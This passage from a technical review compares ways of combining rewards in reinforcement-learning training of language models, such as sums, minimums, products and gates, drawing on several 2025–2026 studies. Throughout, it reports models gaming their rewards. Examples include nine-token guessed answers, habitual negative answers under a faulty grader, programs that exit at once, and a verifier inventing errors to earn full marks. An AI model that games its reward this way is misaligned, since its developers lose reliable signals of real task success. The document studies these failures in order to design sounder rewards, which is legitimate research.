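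A judge's errors can also be correlated across criteria, as in the halo effect, where a good general impression raises every mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, measured an average correlation of 0.26 between the residuals of a judge's marks on different criteria, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. On two sets of essays that people had also marked, no LLM judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters.

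When every criterion must pass, a halo effect works like an error shared across an ensemble. If a confident, polished style makes the judge more likely to pass every criterion, a policy can satisfy them all by improving its style. ProRubric's training judge was open to this risk because it read the whole rubric and returned all its verdicts at once. Scoring each criterion in a separate call and multiplying the verdicts might weaken the halo, but it would also bring back the full effect of wrong rejections.

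## Training experiments that pair correctness with an easier or faulty reward

Developers often add a secondary reward to a reliable main one, such as a bonus for short answers on top of a check that the answer is right. Li and colleagues tested what happens to correctness when the secondary reward is much easier to earn, or is wrong. One of their rules for combining the two rewards was to take the minimum, so their experiments also show how a conjunctive reward behaves when both scores are pass-or-fail and one comes from a check against a known answer.

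They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard math problems, using GRPO for 500 steps with at most 512 tokens per response. The main reward was 1 if the final answer was correct. One secondary reward was 1 if the response had fewer than 200 tokens, a target a developer might set. The other was 1 if the final answer was a negative number, which imitates a bug in a grading program. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers, so this reward conflicts with correctness on nearly all of them.

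### Why a sum moves towards the easier reward

Li and colleagues first analyse a simplified model with one prompt and three kinds of response:

- An idle response earns nothing.
- A shortcut always earns the secondary reward, and also earns the main one with probability η.
- A serious attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

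Let f(main, secondary) be the aggregation rule. The theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, never falls when a reward rises, and gives more for one success than for none:

f(0, 0) < f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) ≤ f(1, 1).

If η and ρ are both below 1, the average GRPO update eventually drives the probability of the shortcut to 1, whatever mix of responses the model starts with. The shortcut wins because its expected reward is higher by

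(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)).

For example, if η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a serious attempt is correct 91% of the time. Under the sum, a serious attempt earns an average reward of 1.01, while the shortcut earns 1.1. In an exact calculation, a policy started with 45% serious attempts and 5% shortcuts. Its share of serious attempts rose at first, but after about 10,000 updates it chose the shortcut 99% of the time.

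As expected, training finds the response with the highest expected sum. The theorem also shows that starting with a policy that solves most problems doesn't permanently prevent this, and that GRPO's normalization doesn't change the outcome. Whether the outcome is bad depends on the true reward. If correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the true reward falls from 0.83 for serious attempts to 0.19 for shortcuts. Someone who valued the two equally would be better off with the shortcuts.

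### Why a minimum or product falls outside the theorem

The minimum or product of two binary rewards is 0 for both (0, 1) and (0, 0). Satisfying only one reward therefore earns no more than satisfying neither, so the theorem doesn't apply.

In the simplified model, the minimum rewards a shortcut and a serious attempt equally, because both achieve joint success with probability η. Li and colleagues prove that when two kinds of response have the same distribution of rewards, training settles on whichever was more common at the start. If joint success is impossible, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing.

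The theorem applies to a product unless a failure makes it zero. If a sigmoid converts raw scores of 2 for a pass and −2 for a fail into 0.88 and 0.12, the product is 0.78 for two passes, 0.105 for one and 0.014 for none. One pass again gets a higher reward than none, so the theorem applies.

Adding the logarithms of these probabilities, as Wang and colleagues do, weakens the conjunction further. The totals, about −0.25, −2.25 and −4.25, are equally spaced, so after GRPO's normalization they give the same advantages as a plain sum. Li and colleagues also tested this version, and its results matched the sum's to within noise. The log-sigmoid rule can therefore lose its conjunctive effect when scores are binary, although it worked well with reward models' continuous scores.

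### How the minimum did

The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solved within four attempts. The gate in the last row is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
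| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × secondary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, the minimum did no better than the sum. With the faulty reward, the minimum did much better than the sum on the smaller model, but both did about equally badly on the larger one. Noise in held-out accuracy is about 0.02, so the large gaps are clear, but small ones, such as the gate's lead over correctness alone on negative answers, could be due to noise.

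### Guessing as the easiest route to joint success

Under the brevity reward, both the sum and the minimum led to answers of about nine tokens that contained only a guessed number. For the sum, the theorem predicts this. For the minimum, the accuracy of single attempts explains it better:

| Model and reward | Average length (tokens) | Correct | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 479 | 6.8% | 0.6% |
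| 1.7B, correctness alone | 328 | 31.0% | 4.3% |
| 1.7B, minimum | 9 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1.7B, gate | 220 | 28.2% | 16.4% |
| 4B, untrained | 497 | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| 4B, correctness alone | 310 | 50.3% | 11.8% |
| 4B, minimum | 9 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 4B, gate | 175 | 43.8% | 33.2% |

A long correct answer gets no reward under the minimum, so training doesn't reinforce the reasoning that produced it. A bare guess is always short and sometimes right. For the smaller model, guesses were right 12.5% of the time, whereas the model trained on correctness alone gave an answer that was both correct and short only 4.3% of the time. Guessing therefore gets a higher average reward under the minimum than that model's way of solving problems.

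Training on the minimum also produced fewer answers that were both correct and short than training on the gate did (20.5% against 33.2% on the larger model), even though the minimum rewards only those answers. Even a developer who wanted only such answers would have done better with the gate here. A policy first has to learn to solve problems and then to solve them briefly, and the minimum does not reward the first step.

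Guessing also meant that repeated attempts helped little. The smaller model trained with the minimum solved 12.5% of problems in one attempt and only 14.2% in four, because it usually repeated the same guess.

The minimum did better when the models could more easily produce short, correct answers. Li and colleagues also trained Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on easier problems, about half of which the models could already solve, and set the limit at 128 tokens. With the minimum, both models kept an accuracy of 55–62% by reasoning within the limit. With the sum, the smaller model ended up guessing and was right less than 30% of the time. Keeping answers short still lowered accuracy, since training on correctness alone gave about 77%.

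This helps reconcile the result with ProRubric's success on medical checklists. ProRubric gave credit for each group of criteria that an answer fully met, even when the answer failed other groups, so it could earn some reward without meeting every requirement.

### A faulty score as a veto

With the reward for negative answers, one of the scores in the minimum is wrong. If the correct answer is 4, a response of 4 fails the faulty check and a response of −4 fails the correctness check, so neither earns a reward. The faulty score makes about 95% of the problems useless for training, because no response to them can earn a reward.

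All of the training signal comes from the remaining 5% of problems, where the correct answer is negative. Habitually answering with negative numbers helps on those problems and does no harm on the others, where the reward is zero whatever the answer. The larger Qwen model learned this habit and gave negative answers 76% of the time. The smaller one gave them only 3.9% of the time and learned some general mathematics from the few problems where a reward was possible, although less than it learned from correctness alone.

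The Llama models were more capable to begin with. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 81% of its problems within four attempts, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 87%. After training on the minimum, they solved 8% and 24%. After training on the sum, each solved about 8%. Taking the minimum stops a policy from scoring well on the faulty reward alone, but it doesn't protect the abilities the policy already has.

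### A gate that still pays for the main reward

Li and colleagues propose an asymmetric product. For a main reward M and one secondary reward S, both 0 or 1, it is

M × (1 + λS)/(1 + λ),

where λ sets the size of the bonus for the secondary reward. The first factor is zero when the main condition fails. The second never reaches zero, since it is 1/(1 + λ) when S = 0 and 1 when S = 1. With several secondary rewards, the sum of λₖSₖ replaces λS and the sum of the λₖ replaces λ in the denominator. The four outcomes earn:

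| Outcome | Sum | Minimum | Gate | Gate with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secondary only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main only | 1 | 0 | 1/(1 + λ) | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate equals the main reward at λ = 0 and approaches the minimum as λ grows without limit. The gate and the minimum therefore differ only in the score they give a response that earns the main reward alone.

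Giving even a little credit for correct but long answers raised accuracy substantially. On the smaller Qwen model with the brevity reward, Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4, and accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%. At λ = 4, a long correct answer receives only a fifth as much reward as a short correct one, yet accuracy was about twice the 12.5% reached with the minimum.

GRPO's normalization explains why. Suppose one response in a group of eight is correct but long, and the other seven are wrong. The correct one gets a reward of 0.5 at λ = 1 or 0.2 at λ = 4, but dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it the same advantage of about +2.6. The size of the bonus matters only when the group also contains a response that is both correct and short. The policy thus learns at full strength from its first correct answers, and is pushed to be brief once it can produce answers that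 are both correct and short. Under the minimum, the long correct answer would get the same zero reward as the other seven, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

The same normalization undermines the more obvious remedy of giving the secondary reward a small weight in a sum. The small weight has no effect on the hardest problems, where no response in a group is correct. If one of eight incorrect responses gives a negative number and the weight is 0.1, the rewards are 0.1 and seven zeros. The negative answer then gets an advantage of +2.6, just as it would with a weight of 1. For the smaller model with the faulty reward, Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and an accuracy of 2–3%. A weight of 0.1 did work on the larger model.

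Adding a KL penalty didn't make training on the summed reward work either. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the policy still collapsed, and with a weight of 1, it learned almost nothing.

Li and colleagues prove a counterpart to their first theorem for the gate. If M is the main reward, the average GRPO update in the simplified model leads to serious attempts from any starting mix and for any λ above zero, provided that serious attempts sometimes succeed alone (ρ > 0) and joint success isn't certain (η < 1). This can take many updates. One calculation, with shortcuts common at the start and few successes on the main reward alone, required 1.2 million.

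Compared with training on correctness alone, the gate lowered pass@4 by 3–5 points under the brevity reward and shortened answers by 33% and 44%. Results were similar for programming, where the main reward was for passing every test and the secondary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. The two Qwen models solved 35.5% and 59.5% of problems within four attempts with the gate, 32.5% and 59.3% with correctness alone, and 9.6% and 35.0% with the sum. Correct programs earned a speed bonus under the gate, and programs ran somewhat faster on average than after training on correctness alone.

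When Li and colleagues lowered the time limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, models trained on the sum learned to write programs that exited immediately. The smaller model solved no problems. With the gate, both models' results stayed close to those from training on correctness alone. Li and colleagues didn't test the minimum in these programming experiments.

### Choosing the main reward

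How well a gate works depends on the choice of main reward. Li and colleagues choose it by training a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then sample responses from each trained copy and measure its KL divergence from the starting model per generated token. They use the reward whose copy diverged least as the main one.

The test relies on the idea that exploiting a reward usually requires unusual behaviour. A model rarely answers a hard problem with nine tokens, so a policy that always does this has moved far from its starting point. On the smaller Qwen model, the divergence per token was 3.47 after training on brevity and 0.29 after training on correctness. The test picked correctness in every setting. The gap was smallest on the larger model, where divergence was 1.46 after training on negative answers and 0.52 after training on correctness.

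Sampling from the trained copy matters. On the larger model, the divergence measured on the original model's responses was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so the test would have picked the wrong reward. The original model almost never writes nine-token guesses, so its responses don't show how strange the new behaviour is.

A reward that is always zero produces no training signal, so it doesn't move the model, and the test would wrongly select it as the main reward. In one mathematics run in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) accidentally used a format check meant for another task, which gave zero to every answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small movement doesn't prove a reward matches the true reward. In their experiments, correctness was clearly the main reward even without the test.

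The gate also needs a trustworthy main reward. If the policy learns to exploit the main reward, the gate gives it the same reward as the main reward alone would. A gate works better when the secondary reward measures a preference rather than a requirement. If helpfulness is the main reward and harmlessness the secondary one, a helpful but harmful response still gets half the maximum reward at λ = 1. Li and colleagues leave cases with several main rewards, or with no reward that deserves priority, to future work.

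### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of failure in September 2026 and tried to correct it without choosing a main reward. Their mathematics experiment summed rewards for accuracy, format and length. With equal weights, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers, which earn two of the three points. As these answers became more common, fewer groups contained a correct answer to learn from.

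Their remedy, described earlier, shifts weight towards rewards that lag, fluctuate or stop improving. The largest effect comes from a factor of log(1 + exp(5 × gap)), where the gap is the mean of all the rewards' averages minus the reward's own average. If accuracy averages 0.3 and the other two rewards average 0.95, this factor alone raises accuracy's weight from 1 to about 2.4 and lowers the other two weights from 1 to about 0.3 each. A wrong answer that is short and correctly formatted then earns 0.6, and a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.4.

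Besides raising accuracy in mathematics, the method helped Llama 3.1 8B answer questions with citations. Compared with fixed weights, it increased the average correctness score from 37.4 to 65.7 and the citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. When the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly improve together, the average score rose by only about half a point. The method therefore helps most when one reward is much harder to earn than the others.

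Part of the gain in mathematics came from correcting a failure specific to GRPO. With the same fixed weights, average accuracy was 37.5% under GRPO, 54.3% under PPO and 52.5% under *GDPO*'s separate normalization. The PPO and *GDPO* results were still slightly below the untrained model's 55.9%. Adaptive weights raised them to 57.8% and 57.2%, respectively.

Adaptive weighting assumes that every reward is valid, as Yuan and colleagues recognize. It would probably work badly with the reward for negative answers. Before training, the Qwen models gave negative answers less than 1% of the time and correct ones 5–7% of the time, so the faulty reward would appear to lag furthest behind and get the most weight. Adaptive weighting can fail when any of the rewards is faulty, whereas the gate fails when the main reward is faulty.

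### Normalizing each reward before adding

MO-GRPO, the method by Ichihara and colleagues described earlier, standardizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. *GDPO* does the same, then normalizes the total across the whole batch. On a tool-use task with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for standard GRPO, and 80.7% of its outputs had the correct format, compared with 76.3%.

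Normalizing rewards puts them on the same scale but doesn't make an easy reward harder to get. Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward. When they paired correctness with a reward for brevity, its pass@4 was 0.151 and 0.217 on the two Qwen models. With a reward for negative answers instead, it was 0.033 and 0.021, about as bad as the sum. Their theorem doesn't cover this method, because two responses with the same total can get different advantages. In the simplified model, the method sometimes preserved serious attempts when joint success was common enough, but it didn't in the experiments.

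*GDPO* also tested a length reward that counts only when the answer is correct. This turns out to be the same gate. Correctness plus gated brevity is M + MS = M(1 + S), which is exactly twice Li and colleagues' formula at λ = 1, and GRPO's normalization removes the factor of two. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and a limit of 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a competition-level mathematics test, followed by the share of responses over the limit:

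| Method | Ordinary length reward | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.3%, 29.2% |
| *GDPO* | 53.1%, 0.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |

The untrained model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time, so only gating combined with separate normalization improved on its accuracy. Averaged over all five mathematics benchmarks in the paper, gating left GRPO at 68.3% and raised GDPO from 68.9% to 70.3%. These effects are small compared with the collapses in the Qwen experiments, probably because a 4,000-token limit leaves room for real reasoning. Simply adding the rewards is most dangerous when meeting the easy condition prevents the model from doing the hard task.

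The same experiments confirm that giving a reward a smaller weight is an unreliable way to lower its priority. Cutting the weight of the ordinary length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit, and only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect. With the gated reward, violations rose steadily as the weight was lowered.

### Removing correlations between rewards

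Normalizing each reward separately still double-counts anything that two rewards share. If format and accuracy usually rise together, their sum gives extra weight to whatever makes them do so. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by whitening the rewards, which means transforming the standardized scores to be uncorrelated before adding them.

Whitening two rewards with weights a > b > 0 makes the second reward's weight negative when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the transformed weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalizes increases in the second reward.

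This happened when Olaleye and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and format. They gated the format reward on accuracy, and since most correct answers were also well formatted, the two scores were almost identical. During training, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy continued to rise. Gating correlates the rewards by design, so combining it with whitening can reverse the reward the developer meant to keep.

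On tool-use tasks, the method never improved held-out accuracy over *GDPO*. With two rewards, its training reward was also lower (0.970 compared with 0.985). With three rewards, its training reward was 3.8% higher, but held-out accuracy was not significantly different (43.8% compared with 44.6%). With four rewards, its training reward was 3.9% higher, but held-out accuracy was about three points lower. The higher training reward is therefore not evidence of a better model. It may not come from whitening either, because the method also standardizes each reward across the whole batch instead of within each group, and Olaleye and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately with three or four rewards.

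In *GEOMA*, Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues also remove correlations, but then replace the sum with either Nash welfare, which is a product, or a soft minimum. In mathematics, they report 1.5% higher average accuracy than *GDPO* and 1.5 times its token efficiency. This is encouraging for products, though the result measures the combined effect of decorrelation and the new rule.

### A soft minimum of normalized rewards

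*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) keeps *GDPO*'s separate normalization but replaces the average of the rewards with the soft minimum described earlier. With k = 1/β, a small k gives the mean and a large k gives the minimum.

Standardizing each reward within a group before combining them removes one form of the veto. If no response in the group earns the faulty reward, its standardized value is 0 for every response. Standardized correctness is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones, so a strict minimum gives correct answers 0 and wrong ones less than 0. The veto returns when the faulty reward varies within the group. Suppose the faulty reward favors short responses, and that of eight responses, two are correct but long, two are short but wrong, and four are long and wrong. Each reward standardizes to +1.73 for its two successes and −0.58 for the rest, so the strict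 minimum is −0.58 for all eight. A soft minimum with k = 1 gives about 0.02 to both the long correct answers and the short wrong ones, so it ranks them above the other four but doesn't favor the correct answers over the short wrong ones.

Montero and colleagues didn't test so sharp a conflict. They trained Qwen2.5 models on medical checklists of 5 to 17 criteria and measured the HealthBench score with five random seeds. Each cell gives the average score at the best checkpoint, then at the end of training:

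| Model | Mean (*GDPO*) | Minimum | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.180, 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.214, 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.207, 0.042 | 0.243, 0.157 | 0.254, 0.217 |

The soft minimum mainly reduced the decline in performance late in training. The researchers tuned its schedule for k, which rose from 0.5 to 2, with the 7-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark, so the result at that size is somewhat inflated. They used the schedule unchanged for the other two models. The strict minimum beat the mean at the end of training in all three cases, but only slightly at 7 billion parameters.

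They also measured directly how much influence a noisy score gains. On the 3-billion-parameter model, they took the criterion that was usually weakest and flipped half its verdicts at random, which made it pure noise. The strict minimum then gave that criterion 2.1 times the influence it would have had with equal weights, and the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times.

This confirms that taking the minimum gives a noisy score extra influence, and that a softer rule limits the effect. Yet corrupting the criterion changed the HealthBench score by less than 0.01 under every rule. With many criteria, the others keep most of the influence even if the noisy one's share doubles, which would not be true with only two rewards. The policy also could not exploit the random flips, whereas a policy could earn the reward for negative answers every time.

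## Reports from model builders on multiplied and gated rewards

The experiments described so far mostly changed one rule and kept the rest of the training fixed. Teams building a model for use rarely do this, because every extra run is expensive and their aim is a good model. Their reports show which reward rules they chose and what went wrong. But if a team changes the reward, the data and the algorithm together, nobody can tell how much the reward contributed to any improvement.

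### A search agent that earned points for wrong answers

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The main one was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of the answer match the correct answer. The others were a reward for basing the answer on retrieved text and three penalties, for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed search commands.

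The last four parts counted even when the answer was wrong. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the share of held-out questions answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training score rose to about 0.50. Training broke down at step 1,302. Suspecting that the length limit was cutting answers off, Verma doubled it, but training broke down again at step 1,416.

Verma says the model learned to look busy. But at step 1,000 it made only about one search per question, according to the log, which looks more like avoiding the penalties.

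The repaired reward is

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding reward − penalties),

with a weight on each secondary part. The factor F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma argues that the gate has to be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, but GRPO uses only the reward's value. The real advantage of a smooth gate is that partly correct answers get partial credit.

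This gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer gets the same score after one search as after twenty. For agents that fill in web forms, Verma instead recommends always applying penalties for invalid, unsafe and repeated actions, and making only extras such as an efficiency bonus depend on success. Verma also warns that a gate can't help if almost every answer scores zero, and suggests first training on example answers or giving partial credit.

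The evidence that the gate fixes the failure is weaker than the evidence that the failure occurs. In later tests, training on F1 alone collapsed by about step 600. Training on the ungated sum did not collapse, but it did worse than training on the gated version. So in those tests the gate improved the result but wasn't needed to prevent collapse. The best agent also used Clip-Cov, a method that stops the model from settling too early on a few favoured responses.

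There is no reliable before-and-after figure either. Two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not worked out why they differ. The ungated agent's accuracy at step 500 was between the two, at 26.8%.

*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a report on a medical search agent, has a cleaner comparison of adding and gating rewards. When the builders added a format score to the correctness score, format improved steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. When they counted the format score only for correct answers, both improved. This matches what Li and colleagues found with brevity and correctness.

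### Format and language checks as factors

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters to reason in Cantonese. Their reward is

language factor × format check × (0.5 × correctness + 0.5 × secondary score).

The secondary score averages three measures: signs of step-by-step reasoning, the length of the response and the length of the reasoning.

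The format check gives zero unless the output starts with exactly one reasoning section that isn't empty, and it rejects fillers such as "none" and "no reasoning". It guards against a defect from an earlier training stage, when the builders removed the reasoning from a quarter of the smaller model's training examples so that it could still answer without reasoning when asked to. The model then left its reasoning section empty in 64.5% of its outputs, measured over four outputs for each of 60,850 prompts. A round of preference training largely repaired this before reinforcement learning began.

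When a prompt calls for Cantonese, the language factor is 1 for a response in Cantonese, 0.1 for Mandarin-style written Chinese and 0 for text mostly in the Latin alphabet. The factor also falls if more than 5% of the Chinese characters are simplified, and reaches 0 at 20%.

The builders considered making language a fourth secondary measure, but it would then have counted for only an eighth of the total. A correct answer in Mandarin with full marks on everything else would have scored 0.875, and a wrong answer in Cantonese would have scored 0.5. With the multiplier, the Mandarin answer scores 0.1 and the Cantonese answer still scores 0.5.

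A wrong answer can therefore earn half the maximum reward if it has the right language, format and length. Verma's agent failed under a similar arrangement, but *CantoneseLLM v2* reports no such collapse. This may be because reasoning at a suitable length doesn't interfere with answering correctly.

By the end of training, the smaller model's language factor was close to 1 on every kind of task except programming, where it reached 0.76. The larger model's benchmark average rose from 64.2 to 73.2 during reinforcement learning. But the builders ran each stage once and did not train a version that added the language score instead of multiplying by it, so the improvement could have come from the practice problems. As a side effect of the multiplier, after the first round of reinforcement learning the larger model answered mathematics problems in Cantonese 87.1% of the time even when the prompt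 asked for written Chinese.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, train models to answer a question and then state whether they are sure. Here too, the rewards for accuracy and appropriate confidence count only if the format is fully correct. The format reward gives partial credit, 0.125 for each of four required tags and 0.5 for putting them in the right order, so a model that hasn't yet learned the format can still make progress.

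### Learned scores as factors

Multiplying a reward by another model's score is riskier, because a mistakenly low score can cancel a deserved reward, but at least two leading laboratories have done it.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its errors and grades it 0, 0.5 or 1. The original reward was a format check multiplied by a score for how close the grade came to an expert's. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the errors. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed errors were real and justified the grade. The new reward is

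R_format × R_score × R_meta.

A correct grade supported only by invented errors now earns little or nothing. The verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before, and the average quality of its analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, whether or not they are better.

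The model that writes the proofs has a different reward. It grades its own proof, and it earns

R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score).

The self-assessment score is itself the product of how close the model's grade is to the verifier's and how well its analysis justifies that grade. A model that writes a worthless proof can earn 0.24 if it grades the proof as worthless, but earns 0 if it grades it as perfect. If the proof score were a factor too, the model would earn 0 either way, and the reward would not encourage honest grading of failed proofs.

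Shao and colleagues combine the verifier's repeated grades of the same proof in two ways. To choose which proofs to improve, they rank them by the average of 64 grades. To label new training proofs automatically, they use the lowest grade, but only if enough of the analyses that gave it pass the meta-verifier's check, so one mistaken analysis can't determine the label.

Human experts gave the finished system 118 out of 120 for its proofs on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. A system trained with a reward that multiplies learned scores can therefore perform very well, but the researchers don't report a run that added the scores instead.

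*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that OpenAI used in GPT-5's safety training. For each safety-related prompt, one reward model scores helpfulness, h, and another scores safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s.

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness rewards could have left the model with no useful training signal on clearly malicious requests, since complying is unsafe and refusing is unhelpful. OpenAI avoided this by counting a refusal as helpful if it was well explained and offered useful alternatives.

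The stated aim is to be as helpful as possible within the safety rules, but multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) enforces a rule strictly only when s = 0. A borderline response with h = 1 and s = 0.7 gets a reward of 0.7, while a fully safe response with h = 0.6 gets 0.6. If helpfulness must never make up for breaking a rule, the designer also needs a threshold on safety.

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts. Compared with a similar model trained to refuse, the new model was more helpful overall, safer on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. But the two models also learned from different example answers, and neither used a sum of helpfulness and safety. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are better evidence on how multiplying compares with adding, because they tested a product-like rule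 against a sum.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared two ways to discourage long responses. One multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length, and the other applies a length penalty only when the reward is above a threshold. The two are equivalent when answers are scored only as right or wrong. With continuous scores from a reward model, the versions with thresholds earned less reward and made responses too short, while multiplication shortened responses without lowering the reward.

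### A geometric mean for designing molecules

*C-MORAL* trains language models to modify a molecule so that some predicted properties improve and others stay within a narrow range. The reward is the geometric mean of the property scores. For a property that should improve, the score is a sigmoid that equals 0.5 at the target value and approaches 1 beyond it. For a property that should stay within a range, the score is the product of two sigmoids, which is high inside the range and low outside it.

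The researchers justify the geometric mean as a stand-in for the minimum partly by its gradient, which, like the product's, gives the lowest score the most weight. They also argue that a sum tends to pick extreme solutions when properties conflict, but this happens only if a compromise has a lower total than the extremes.

Unlike most builders, they also trained with an arithmetic mean. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved every property that needed improvement and kept the others in range. The second column gives results with GRPO, and the third with the separate normalization from *GDPO*. Because that normalization produces negative numbers, the researchers replaced the geometric mean with a soft minimum.

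| Reward | GRPO | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean or soft minimum | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| The same, with sigmoid scaling | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Some of the geometric mean's gain in the GRPO column may come from its insensitivity to units, since the properties have very different scales. Units can't explain the result in the third column, where the properties had already been normalized to the same scale and the arithmetic mean did even worse. That result is the strongest evidence for a non-additive rule in any of the builders' reports.

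But success here means satisfying every condition, which is what the geometric mean rewards. The same software predicted the properties during both training and testing, so only laboratory measurements could show whether the model learned to exploit errors in the predictions.

### What builders multiply and what they add

| Report | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Verma | Gate based on F1 | Grounding reward and penalties |
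| *QuarkMedSearch* | Correctness, as a gate on format | Gated format score |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Format and language | Correctness, reasoning signs and lengths |
| An and Xu | Format, as a gate | Accuracy and confidence |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2*, verifier | Format, grade accuracy and quality of analysis | Nothing |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2*, proof writer | Format | Proof quality and self-assessment |
| OpenAI | Helpfulness and safety | Nothing |
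| *C-MORAL* | All properties | Nothing |

The most common all-or-nothing factor is a format check. A program can check format with little compute and almost no errors, so false rejections are rare. When builders multiply by a learned score, they usually let it take intermediate values, so an imperfect judgment lowers the reward without necessarily making it zero. Lv and colleagues similarly found that their soft gates outperformed their hard ones.

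Builders tend to add component scores rather than multiply them when success on one should still count if another fails. For example, an honest assessment of a bad proof should still earn some reward. The scores that builders do multiply measure different requirements, so the reports provide little evidence on whether multiplying is a good way to combine an ensemble, whose members all score the same quality.

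### Failures that nobody publishes

Published reports probably make multiplication and gating look more reliable than they are, because teams mostly publish the recipes that worked. A team whose multiplied reward gave zero to nearly every response would probably notice quickly, change the rule and never mention the failure. A sum that fails slowly, with a rising score and falling accuracy, is more likely to be reported because the failure explains why the team switched to a gate. Teams that used a sum without trouble have little reason to discuss it.

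Random variation can also make a new reward rule look better than it is. Verma found a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random seed. If two reward rules were equally good and a team trained once with each, the new rule would lead by at least 5 points about 24% of the time. If only those teams published, every report would show a large improvement. Verma calculated that reliably detecting a real 5-point difference takes about 16 runs of each version, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. The 16- and 28-point gaps between the arithmetic mean and its replacements in *C-MORAL* are much harder to explain by chance.
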